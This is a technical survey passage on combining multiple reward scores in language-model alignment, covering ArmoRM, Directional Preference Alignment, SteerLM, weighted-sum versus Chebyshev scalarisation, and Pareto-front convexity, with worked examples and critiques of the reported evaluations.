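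Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, and the correction removes this part of the correlation between reward and verbosity along with the bias. The relationship between length and quality also varies between datasets. In human ratings, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so a λ that suits UltraFeedback may be too large or too small elsewhere. Like DPA, ArmoRM applies a verbosity score learned from HelpSteer to UltraFeedback's longer answers, and the correction will be too weak if that score underestimates how verbose they are.

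A small outside test is consistent with the correction working on average. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gave ArmoRM pairs of answers designed to expose particular biases and reported Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the spread of the scores. The effect of length was close to zero (−0.02). ArmoRM did favour confident wording (+2.40) and heavier formatting (+0.91), but a correction for verbosity alone would not necessarily remove those biases. The length test used only three pairs and the other two tests used two each, which Nadaf warns is too few for firm claims.

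### What explains ArmoRM's benchmark score

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests reward models on chat, reasoning and safety. The benchmark's overall score gives full weight to four main categories and half weight to "prior sets", which come from older preference datasets.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets | Overall |
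|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone, 8B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| HelpSteer2 model, 340B | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 89.3 |

ArmoRM beats the model that supplied its backbone by 5.4 points and comes within 0.3 points of a 340B model, which is more than 40 times its size. The gap to the 340B model depends partly on whether the score includes the prior sets. NVIDIA's team leaves them out because they are test sets of existing preference datasets and favour models trained on the matching training data. ArmoRM's gate was trained on some of those datasets. Without the prior sets, ArmoRM scores 90.8 and the 340B model scores 92.0.

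Wang and colleagues credit the improvement over the backbone's original model to ArmoRM's design and its gate. However, ArmoRM also had extra training data, with more than half a million rated answers for the 19 scores and roughly a million comparisons for the gate. The paper has no ablation (a test that removes one part at a time), so it doesn't show how much of the 5.4-point improvement came from the gate, the correction or the data.

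Some algebra narrows the possibilities. With fixed weights v, the total would be

vᵀWᵀf(x, y) = (Wv)ᵀf(x, y),

and Wv is a single column of numbers, just like the head of a scalar reward model. The verbosity correction only adds and subtracts scores, so it doesn't change this. With fixed weights, then, 19 scores on frozen features can't produce any ranking that one well-chosen scalar head couldn't. ArmoRM's gain must come from the gate, which in effect gives each prompt its own head, or from a better choice of head. The extra data could have supplied that better choice.

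The largest gains are on Reasoning (10.9 points) and Chat Hard (11.7 points). RewardBench's Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code. The gate's training data included 80,000 comparisons about steps in mathematical solutions and 50,000 about code, so the data is a plausible cause of the Reasoning gain. A different kind of model based on Llama-3 8B, which reads two answers together, scored 94.7 on Reasoning without attribute scores or a gate. But it scored only 65.8 on Chat Hard, so ArmoRM's design may explain more of the gain there. Training a new scalar head on the same frozen features and comparisons, and then adding the 19 scores, the gate and the correction one at a time, would show how much each contributes.

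A high RewardBench score also doesn't guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished prompts from real users. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. On average, models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Another 8B model leads the paper's main results with 84.1. ArmoRM is not among the 21 top models listed there, the lowest of which scores 72.5.

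Malik and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts practical results. When they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on several tasks, the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The correlation was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Policies did much worse when the reward model was trained from a different starting model than the policy, even if the reward model's benchmark score was high. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a better guide for methods that select among sampled answers, as DPA does, than for reinforcement learning.

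### Requiring every score to be good

For any one prompt, ArmoRM's reward is still a weighted sum, so a high score on one attribute can offset a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) proposes a non-linear alternative for when an answer should be good in every respect, such as both helpful and harmless.

They call an answer good on a property if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. With Bradley–Terry rewards, the probability of this is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref), where rᵢ_ref is the reference answer's reward. If the judgements on different properties are independent, the probability that the answer is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which becomes the new reward:

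u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref).

The logarithm also fits how reinforcement learning uses rewards. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(u/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β = 1, the multiplier is the probability that the answer is good on every property.

The paper compares two answers with the following probabilities of being good, here labelled as helpfulness and harmlessness:

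| Answer | Good on helpfulness | Good on harmlessness | Sum of raw rewards | Good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 0.45 |

The two answers have the same total raw reward, measured relative to the reference answers, so training on the sum would favour neither. The transformed reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8 (0.81 / 0.45).

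The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so a small gain in each score is weighted by the probability that the answer is not yet good on that score. For the lopsided answer, the weight is 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, which depend only on the prompt, these weights also depend on the answer.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's comparisons. They compared the transformed sum with ordinary weighted sums, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model, which they had not used in training, scored it above the original policy's median answer on both properties. The transformed sum won more often, both in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 answers and in reinforcement learning. This measure suits the method, because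 it counts only answers that do well on both properties. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

Unlike the ArmoRM paper, this one tests the parts of its method separately, though only for helpfulness. Results improved only when subtracting the reference reward was combined with applying the log-sigmoid. Subtracting the reference reward alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse because Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero point.

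The assumption of independent judgements can fail. Suppose half of the raters are lenient and approve an answer on both properties, while the other half are strict and reject it on both. Each property then has an approval probability of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25 for approval on both, but the actual probability is 0.5.

The formula also doesn't carry over directly to ArmoRM's scores, which come from ratings instead of comparisons. Two scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so σ of the difference would always lie between 0.27 and 0.73, however clearly raters preferred one answer. Over this range the transformed reward is nearly linear in the score, so summing the transformed rewards would behave much like an ordinary weighted sum. A developer would first have to fit a scaling factor, as ArmoRM's gate training does with s.

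Users would set their preferences through the reference answers instead of weights. A less demanding reference for helpfulness makes that score level off sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Reference answers work well for properties that every answer should have. They suit trade-offs such as helpfulness against brevity less well, because a user may accept a longer answer if it is helpful enough, and the weights in a weighted sum set that trade-off directly.

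## How Directional Preference Alignment trains a model to follow a direction

DPA lets the user choose the trade-off between scores by writing the weights into the prompt. A fixed weighted sum or a gate sets that trade-off before the user types anything. DPA uses the reward model only during training, so the policy has to learn to produce answers that suit the given weights on its own. DPA needs only one policy for all the weights, whereas rewarded soups, described in a later section, need a separate policy for each objective.

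### The objective

Wang and colleagues reward an answer y to a prompt x with the weighted sum from the first section, taking the weights from the user's preference direction v (a vector of length 1):

R(x, v, y) = vᵀr(x, y).

The policy π reads both x and v before it answers. For one direction, its performance is the average reward over prompts and over its own answers to them:

J(v, π) = E[R(x, v, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x, v).

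Training looks for the policy with the highest average performance over all directions:

max E[J(v, π)], with v drawn from P.

P is a probability distribution over directions that represents the intended users. If the policy could treat every direction separately, only the range of directions P covers would matter, because improving the answers for one direction would not worsen them for others. A real network uses the same parameters for all directions, so it will probably give worse answers for rare ones. Wang and colleagues fix P in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) presents MAESTRO, which also puts the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", but chooses the distribution adversarially during training. This presumably directs more of the training at trade-offs the policy handles badly.

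DPA only selects among n answers, and the length of v doesn't affect which one scores highest. With two objectives, a single angle θ is therefore enough to specify a preference: v = ⟨cos θ, sin θ⟩. The length would matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β, so a user who chose larger weights would get a policy further from the reference model.

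Percentage weights, like those in MAESTRO's prompt, can't be negative, so a user who wants brevity would need a separate score for conciseness. DPA allows negative weights, so it can give the verbosity score a negative weight for that user and, in principle, a positive weight for a user who wants more detail.

The three invented answers from the first section show how the choice changes with the angle. Their scores for helpfulness and verbosity are (70, 80) for A, (60, 45) for B and (45, 20) for C.

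| Direction | Angle | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0⟩ | 0° | 70 | 60 | 45 | A |
| ⟨0.95, −0.31⟩ | −18° | 41.7 | 43.1 | 36.6 | B |
| ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ | −37° | 8 | 21 | 24 | C |

The ratio of the two weights determines how much helpfulness the user will give up to remove one point of verbosity. At ⟨0.95, −0.31⟩, it is about a third of a point. Going from A to B loses 10 points of helpfulness and removes 35 points of verbosity, or 0.29 per point, so B scores higher than A at angles below about −16°. Going from B to C loses 0.6 per point, so C scores higher than B below about −31°.

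To choose an angle sensibly, a user needs to know roughly what a point is worth. The team's public code repository, RLHFlow's *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024), converts one level on HelpSteer's 0–4 scale to 20 points. At −45° the weights have equal size, so one level less verbosity is worth 20 points of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues expect that varying v will reach much of the Pareto front, though weighted sums can miss some trade-offs (see the next section).

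### The training loop

To maximise this objective, Wang and colleagues use rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They decided against proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, because it is unstable, needs many samples and takes a lot of GPU memory. One round of DPA works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and a direction, and write the direction into the system prompt, the instruction that comes before the user's message.
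2. Sample n answers from the current policy.
3. Score each answer with the reward model and calculate its total, vᵀr.
4. Keep the answer with the highest total, together with its prompt and direction, and discard the others.
5. Fine-tune on the answers kept, with the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

The next round samples from the policy that this one produced.

In the paper's example, the system prompt contains an instruction to give a response that maximises "helpfulness\*0.8 - verbosity\*0.6". The released model takes whole numbers, so an angle of −15° becomes weights of 97 and −26. The policy doesn't have to calculate a rating from these numbers. If A, B and C were the sampled answers to a prompt, fine-tuning would pair A with weights near ⟨1, 0⟩ and C with weights near ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩. Over many prompts, the policy learns that a more negative verbosity weight goes with a shorter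 answer. Without the weights in the prompt, A and C would be equally correct answers to the same question, and the policy would learn to give a mixture of the two.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet*. DPA's answer at ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ has 140 characters, compared with 869 from a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. RLHFlow's information page for the released model shows an answer of roughly 1,300 characters to a nearly identical request at −15°. These are single examples chosen by the developers, but they show how large a change a user might see.

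Repeating the loop matters because each round can only select from what the policy already produces. If one in 1,000 of the policy's answers is of the kind that the reward model ranks highest, a batch of 16 has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, chance of containing one. A policy that learned to copy the selected answers perfectly would then give such answers 1.6% of the time, rising to 23% after a second round and 98% after a third. Real fine-tuning is much less efficient, since the policy has to generalize what it learned to new prompts. Repeating the loop also doesn't help with answers that the policy never samples, because they can't be selected in any round.

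### Settings and cost

Wang and colleagues started from the supervised checkpoint of Zephyr-β, a chat model based on Mistral-7B. This checkpoint was trained to answer questions but not to follow a direction, so it can't vary its answers to suit one. For the first round, the team therefore trained a separate model on half of UltraFeedback's prompts, using the method from *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), in which the user requests particular scores instead of weights. This model generated 80 answers to each prompt in the other half, with varied targets for helpfulness and verbosity, and the team trained the first DPA policy on the best of them.

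In each later round, Wang and colleagues drew five directions per prompt and sampled 16 answers for each direction. This again gave 80 answers per prompt, of which they kept five for training. They drew the angles uniformly between −45° and 0°, so the directions range from ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩ to ⟨1, 0⟩. They left out positive weights on verbosity because the helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, and training for helpfulness alone already makes answers longer.

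The rounds alternate between the two halves of the prompts, so the policy generates answers to prompts it hasn't trained on and can't repeat memorised answers. Each round also restarts from the supervised checkpoint, so only the selected answers carry over to the next. Restarting probably limits how far the policy drifts, which is useful because the method has no KL penalty. It doesn't stop the reward model's mistakes from accumulating, because the selected answers carry them from round to round. About 15% of the fine-tuning data is original UltraFeedback answers, added to reduce the loss of general ability that RLHF often causes.

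The team ran four rounds at about 60 GPU-hours each, for a total of about 240 GPU-hours, or about 30 hours on its eight A6000 graphics cards. If the team used every training prompt, each later round generated about 2.5 million answers and kept about 155,000.

With these numbers, training also covers its range of directions densely. If weights are rounded to hundredths, as in the released model, only about a hundred different weight pairs lie between 0° and −45°. Each pair would then appear more than 1,000 times per round, so the policy hardly has to interpolate between directions. A third objective would raise the number of combinations into the thousands, and each would appear far less often.

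### SteerLM and unattainable targets

SteerLM differs from DPA in what the numbers in the prompt mean. Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA first trained a model to predict an answer's scores from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity. They used it to label a large collection of conversations. They then trained a policy to reproduce each answer y, given the prompt x and the answer's own scores r, by minimising

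−log P(y | x, r).

Finally, they asked this policy for the highest-quality answers, labelled each answer with the scores it actually received, and trained on these answers as well. A user of the finished model specifies the scores the answer should have.

Dong and colleagues' approach can learn from bad answers because it trains the model on each one together with its low scores, whereas DPA discards 15 of every 16 answers. On 80 test questions that GPT-4 graded, their model earned 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's total when they trained it without scores, and 96.2% when they added scores from human raters.

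Wang and colleagues object that SteerLM lets a user request scores that no answer can get, such as a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1 for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. SteerLM's policy has only learned what answers with given scores look like, so requesting a combination that never occurs may lead to uncontrolled output. A direction always has a best answer, because at least one answer in any finite set of possible answers has the highest total. Wang and colleagues therefore credit DPA with a "feasibility guarantee" that SteerLM lacks.

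The formal definition of feasibility is too strict. It counts a target as infeasible if the dataset contains no answer to that prompt with those scores, so every target would be infeasible for a new prompt. The objection holds as long as no possible answer would get the requested scores.

Even then, a request for scores need not break down. NVIDIA's team acknowledges in the HelpSteer2 paper that the original SteerLM does not enforce the requested scores. To correct this, Wang and colleagues developed SteerLM 2.0, which trains the policy towards

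P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x),

where a stands for the requested scores. The first factor is the probability that answer y has those scores, and the second is the probability that an ordinary supervised model would write y. If no answer fits the request well, the first factor is small for all of them, but it is still larger for some than for others. After rescaling, the result is a normal probability distribution that favours the answers closest to the target.

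The trouble is that "closest" may not match what the user would choose. Suppose someone requests a helpfulness of 100 and a verbosity of 0, and the available answers are A, B and C. Assume also that all three are equally likely beforehand and that the first factor falls as the squared distance from the target grows:

| Requested scores | Squared distance, A | Squared distance, B | Squared distance, C | Closest answer |
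|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 7,300 | 3,625 | 3,425 | C |
| (100, 10) | 5,800 | 2,825 | 3,125 | B |

Both requests are unattainable, and a small change in the second number switches the answer from C to B. The user hasn't said how much helpfulness to give up for brevity, so the distance formula determines the answer. With a direction, the user specifies that trade-off. This seems a better argument for directions than the claim that impossible targets lead to uncontrolled output.

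Choosing good targets also takes knowledge of the dataset. The NVIDIA team requested 4 out of 4 on complexity and verbosity for HelpSteer, but found that requesting 2 worked better for SteerLM models built with HelpSteer2, a dataset whose answers are about three times as long.

There is little direct evidence of how well SteerLM meets its targets. Dong and colleagues took 100 prompts designed to provoke inappropriate answers and raised the requested toxicity from 0 to 9. Average toxicity, measured by a separate classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.063 to 0.104. This is a small effect in the intended direction, though the classifier's definition of toxicity may differ from that of the raters whose scores the model was trained on. SteerLM 2.0 raised NVIDIA's score on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, from 8.17 to 8.28. But the team concentrated on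 one set of targets, so the result doesn't show whether the new version follows different requests more closely.

### What a direction does not guarantee

DPA's guarantee applies to the reward, and the policy can still miss the best answer. The policy normally writes one answer, with no reward model to compare alternatives. It was trained only on the best of each set of 16 samples, which came from earlier versions of itself or from the SteerLM model. The "best" sample is only the one the reward model scores highest.

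The guarantee is weakest for directions that training left out. Training covered only the range from −45° to 0°, an eighth of the circle. RLHFlow recommends a helpfulness weight of at least 71, which corresponds to the −45° limit, since 100 × cos 45° ≈ 71. Yet its repository also gives (0, 1) as a possible direction, which puts all the weight on verbosity and none on helpfulness. The policy was not trained on any direction like this, so it might ignore the numbers or treat them like the nearest ones it was trained on. For such a direction, the DPA network has to extrapolate, much as a SteerLM network does when a user asks for impossible scores.

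*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), which builds on DPA's definitions and its public reward model, attributes brittle behaviour to such a "coverage gap" in the space of preferences. Training on more directions would narrow the gap, but for some directions the highest-scoring answers are ones nobody wants. For example, ⟨0, −1⟩ gives the highest total to the least verbose answer possible, even if it is useless.

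### Results on DPA's own reward model

Wang and colleagues' main test used 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts held out for validation. Each DPA policy wrote two answers to every prompt for each of ten directions. DPA's reward model scored the answers, and the team plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. Each round of DPA gives a curve with one point per direction. The supervised checkpoint and the DPO-trained Zephyr-β don't take a direction as input, so each gives a single point.

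From the first round on, DPA is more helpful than the supervised model, DPO and SteerLM at the same verbosity, so it Pareto-dominates them. Each later round dominates the one before. Wang and colleagues give these results only as a plot, with axes that run from about 62 to 80 for helpfulness and from 40 to 55 for verbosity.

The paper's stated range of test directions is probably missing a minus sign. Both the published version and the preprint give the range as ⟨1, 0⟩ to ⟨0.71, +0.71⟩, but the training range ends at ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩. If the printed test range were correct, nine or ten of the test directions would reward verbosity, which training never did. The paper's diagram of the training loop also omits a minus sign. It shows weights of 0.8 and 0.6 but gives a total of 15 to an answer with scores of (57, 51), which requires a second weight of −0.6 (0.8 × 57 − 0.6 × 51 = 15). The example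 in the released model's instructions also uses a negative angle.

The larger problem is that the test is circular, because the reward model that grades the answers also selected DPA's training data in every round. If it scores confident wording too highly, for instance, DPA will learn to write more confidently and its measured helpfulness will rise. DPO trained on GPT-4's judgements without this reward model, so it could not adapt to the reward model's particular biases. Wang and colleagues warn that DPA can amplify biases in the reward model, and that a policy may learn to produce harmful content if the reward model fails to detect it.

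The comparison with SteerLM has other weaknesses. DPA's first policy learned from the best answers of a SteerLM model, so one would expect it to score higher than SteerLM. The test used five verbosity targets for SteerLM, each paired with the highest helpfulness that occurs with it in UltraFeedback. That maximum could come from one answer to an unusually easy prompt, so the pair may be unreachable for most other prompts. DPA also differs from SteerLM both in using directions and in training on selected answers. Without a version of SteerLM trained on answers selected the same way, it is impossible to tell how much of the advantage comes from directions.

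The test is stronger evidence of control. The plotted scores change with the requested direction, as the objective requires, and the improvement from round to round shows that the loop raises the intended reward.

### Results with other judges

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a different judge, GPT-4-turbo, which compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers it also wrote. Wang and colleagues tested the policy from the fourth round at several directions and plotted its win rates against average answer length. DPA did better than SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO, which it had clearly beaten in the first test. All the win rates are low, between 5% and 12%, as one would expect when a 7B model competes with GPT-4-turbo. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model reflects different preferences from GPT-4-turbo's, so a policy that closely fits one may not score well with the other.

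AlpacaEval is also an imperfect test of DPA. GPT-4-turbo judges the answers without being given the direction the user chose, and language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. A policy that correctly omits some detail at ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩ may therefore lose comparisons for doing what the user asked. Comparing DPA and DPO only at equal lengths would help, as would giving the judge the user's preference. The measured lengths are still useful because measuring them requires no reward model.

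The published version adds an experiment with a third objective, harmlessness. Wang and colleagues trained a new reward model that also learned safety ratings from the BeaverTails dataset, then ran three rounds of DPA on a smaller model, Gemma-2B. They compared the result with a DPO-trained version of the same model on RewardBench's prompts. They used a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to pick the winners, which makes this test less circular. The table gives DPA's win rates in per cent at seven directions, all with a verbosity weight of zero, where 50 is a tie.

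| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 49.9 | 63.9 |
| 0.79 | 0.61 | 44.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 46.2 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 65.6 |
| 0.92 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 65.9 |
| 0.97 | 0.26 | 45.9 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 45.3 | 66.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 66.7 |

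The direction in the first row matches or beats DPO, as Wang and colleagues conclude some directions do, but it is the best of the seven. At most of the others, DPA loses in every category except safety. More importantly, the safety win rate doesn't rise with the weight on harmlessness. It is 66.7% when harmlessness has no weight and 63.9% when it has the same weight as helpfulness. This may be partly because the judge gives one overall score, which might not reward extra caution. Scoring the answers directly for harmlessness would have tested whether the weight controls it, but the paper reports no such scores. The evidence that users can steer a DPA model therefore comes almost entirely from one 7B model and one pair of objectives.

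Independent tests of DPA would help, but other researchers can't easily repeat the training. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes DPA as the closest method to its own but leaves it out of the comparison because the full training code is not public. The reward model and a trained policy are available, so others can at least measure how that policy responds to different directions. They would need to be careful about what they were testing, because the released model's information page lists Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its starting point, while the DPA paper and repository list Zephyr-β's supervised checkpoint.

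## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Some reasonable answers never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, so a user can't get them by choosing a direction. This matters little if only average scores count, because a policy can alternate between other answers and score better on average.

### An answer that no weights select

If answer B from the first section had a verbosity of 60 instead of 45, the scores for helpfulness and verbosity would be (70, 80) for A, (60, 60) for B and (45, 20) for C. B would still be on the Pareto front, since A is more verbose and C is less helpful.

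Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and subtracts p for each point of verbosity. This covers every user who values helpfulness, because only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. The totals are 70 − 80p for A, 60 − 60p for B and 45 − 20p for C.

- B beats A only if 60 − 60p > 70 − 80p, which requires p > 0.5.
- B beats C only if 60 − 60p > 45 − 20p, which requires p < 0.375.

No value of p satisfies both conditions. A has the highest total when p is below 0.417, and C has the highest when p is above that. B comes closest at p = 0.417, where it totals 35 and A and C both total 36.7.

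On a plot of helpfulness against verbosity, B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C, which makes the front non-convex. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which applies multi-objective search to the software around AI agents, uses the term "supported" for outcomes that a weighted sum can recover, which here include A and C but not B.

DPA would switch from A to C at an angle of −22.6°, about halfway through the training range of 0° to −45°. If the policy sampled only these three answers, fine-tuning would pair A with half of the directions and C with the other half, and would always discard B. This could happen with a question that needs either one line or a full explanation, where half an explanation helps little. With 16 samples, one may well be a better medium-length answer, such as the original B.

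### What randomising changes

A policy that gives answer A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has an average helpfulness of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60 and an average verbosity of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. This mixture dominates B on average because it is as helpful and less verbose, so there is no loss on average if a weighted sum never selects B.

The same argument works for any two policies. If their average reward vectors are J₁ and J₂, choosing the first with probability t gives an average of

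tJ₁ + (1 − t)J₂,

which lies on the straight line between them. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be convex. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives weights for which no other attainable average has a higher total. With more than two objectives, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent takes the place of the line.

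*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for language models. Weighted sums recover the whole front if the policy can represent every probability distribution over responses and training finds the best policy for each set of weights. The paper describes these assumptions as easy to satisfy, but a network with a finite number of parameters can only approximate them.

Ties are also a problem. At p = 0.417, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same total, so the weights don't single out the 60/40 mixture. A KL penalty, which DPA lacks, breaks the tie. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that each set of weights then has exactly one best policy, and that varying the weights traces the whole front. This result also assumes an unrestricted policy, and the front is defined on each reward minus the KL penalty.

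Averaging over prompts has much the same effect as randomising. A policy that gives the long answer to 600 of 1,000 similar prompts and the short answer to the other 400 also averages (60, 56). Wang and colleagues plotted DPA's scores as averages over 2,000 prompts, so a point with medium verbosity may reflect a mix of long and short answers rather than answers of medium length.

None of this helps a user who wants one medium-length answer. The mixture gives them a verbosity of either 80 or 20, never close to 56. If they can't use an answer with a verbosity above 65, B would always suit them, but the mixture would do so only 40% of the time.

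### Networks with limited capacity

The convexity argument can fail for a single network that is too small to represent the necessary mixtures. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this in linear networks that learn several prediction tasks through one shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once. With fewer units, it has to trade performance on some tasks against performance on others.

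In an example with three tasks and a single shared unit, the attainable results form several curved surfaces. The solution with balanced performance lies in a valley where the surfaces meet, and no choice of weights can reach it. Hu and colleagues also found the condition under which weights can reach the entire front, for layers with one unit and for layers with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In a simple random model of the one-unit case, the probability of meeting this condition falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

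They then trained 100,000 such networks, each with a random weighting of three tasks from a robot-arm dataset. The results clustered around solutions that did well on only one or two tasks. Two algorithms designed for multi-objective problems found more balanced solutions.

Randomising works here too, since Hu and colleagues show that choosing at random between two trained networks makes the set of attainable averages convex again. Using a weighted sum may also do little harm in practice. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses matched or beat more complex optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement-learning settings. Hu and colleagues' analysis of linear networks doesn't explain such results in modern networks, and they call for a theory that does.

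A language model samples its answers, so it can already split its probability between a long answer and a short one. But a 7B model probably can't find the best split for every prompt and direction. Wang and colleagues claim only that weighted sums can cover "a significant area" of the front, which is easier to defend than full coverage. They cite a paper by Hu and colleagues when they introduce the method, although that paper's main finding is that weighted sums generally miss part of the front.

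### Chebyshev scalarisation

The standard alternative to a weighted sum judges an answer by its worst shortfall. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) traces this method, Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scalarisation, to a 1976 paper by Bowman. It starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best score on each objective, and chooses the answer that minimises

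max λᵢ · |rᵢ − zᵢ|,

where λᵢ is the weight of objective i and the maximum is over the objectives. For A, B and C, the ideal point is a helpfulness of 70 with a verbosity of 20. With weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for verbosity, the calculation is:

| Answer | Weighted helpfulness shortfall | Weighted excess verbosity | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
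| B | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 10 |
| C | 18.75 | 0 | 18.75 | 18.75 |

Minimising the sum of the shortfalls is equivalent to using a weighted sum of the scores, and it selects A. Minimising the larger shortfall selects B whenever the weight on verbosity is between about 0.17 and 0.62 times the weight on helpfulness. As *GaussianPSL* (2025) notes, every Pareto-optimal solution solves the Chebyshev problem for some weights, but nobody knows those weights in advance.

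However, B wins only if the formula is applied to each answer before averaging. Zhong and colleagues apply it to a policy's average scores, and a mixture beats B on that measure too. A policy that gives A about 56% of the time and C otherwise averages (58.9, 53.3). The larger of its two weighted shortfalls is 8.3, compared with 10 for B. If the larger shortfall is instead calculated for each answer and then averaged, the mixture gets 16.7 and B still gets 10. A developer who wants reliably medium-length answers therefore has to use a non-linear reward for each answer, rather than only change the formula applied to the averages.

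*A Framework for Controllable Multi-objective Learning with Annealed Stein Variational Hypernetworks* (2025) points out that the method's maximum isn't smooth, which can hinder gradient-based training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for resource-allocation policies, found a smoothed version the most robust on highly non-convex fronts. The smoothed version still needs an ideal point, which the benchmark's developers had to estimate during training.

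DPA only ranks finished answers, so smoothness wouldn't matter, and it could take the ideal point from the 16 samples. But then adding a losing answer could change which answer wins. Suppose the policy also samples answer D, which scores (90, 90). The ideal helpfulness rises to 90, and the larger weighted shortfalls become 15 for A, 22.5 for B, 33.75 for C and 17.5 for D, so the choice switches from B to A. Adding D can't reorder the other answers under a weighted sum.

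### Evolutionary Soups

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) argue that methods trained on a weighted sum can't reach non-convex regions of the front, and they use evolutionary search instead. They first train one expert per objective, each a small add-on to the same frozen Llama 2 7B model. A gate then uses the model's internal state at each layer to set how much each expert contributes there.

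The search starts with 20 or 40 random gates. In each generation, it combines the parameters of existing gates, adds random changes and scores all the gates on a fresh batch of prompts. It discards dominated gates and builds the next generation from those that add the most to the hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the set dominates. At the end, the system stores the surviving gates with their average scores. A user's weights only determine which stored gate to use, so the user can choose by weighted sum or Chebyshev distance.

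Kong and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. On each, it had the lowest average Chebyshev distance, and the highest average weighted sum among methods that adapt to new preferences without retraining. The results for helpfulness and safety at equal weights, with both scores scaled from 0 to 1, provide the clearest check of the non-convexity claim. The last row of the table is estimated from the published results, which imply that the two experts score roughly (0.98, 0.05) and (0.06, 0.96).

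| Method | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Chebyshev distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Rewarded Soups, which averages the experts' parameters | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| MOD, which mixes the experts' output scores | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| HoE, a gate trained by reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| RiC, which puts rewards in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Separate model trained for these weights | 0.59 | 0.24 |
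| Random choice between the two experts | 0.51 | 0.25 |

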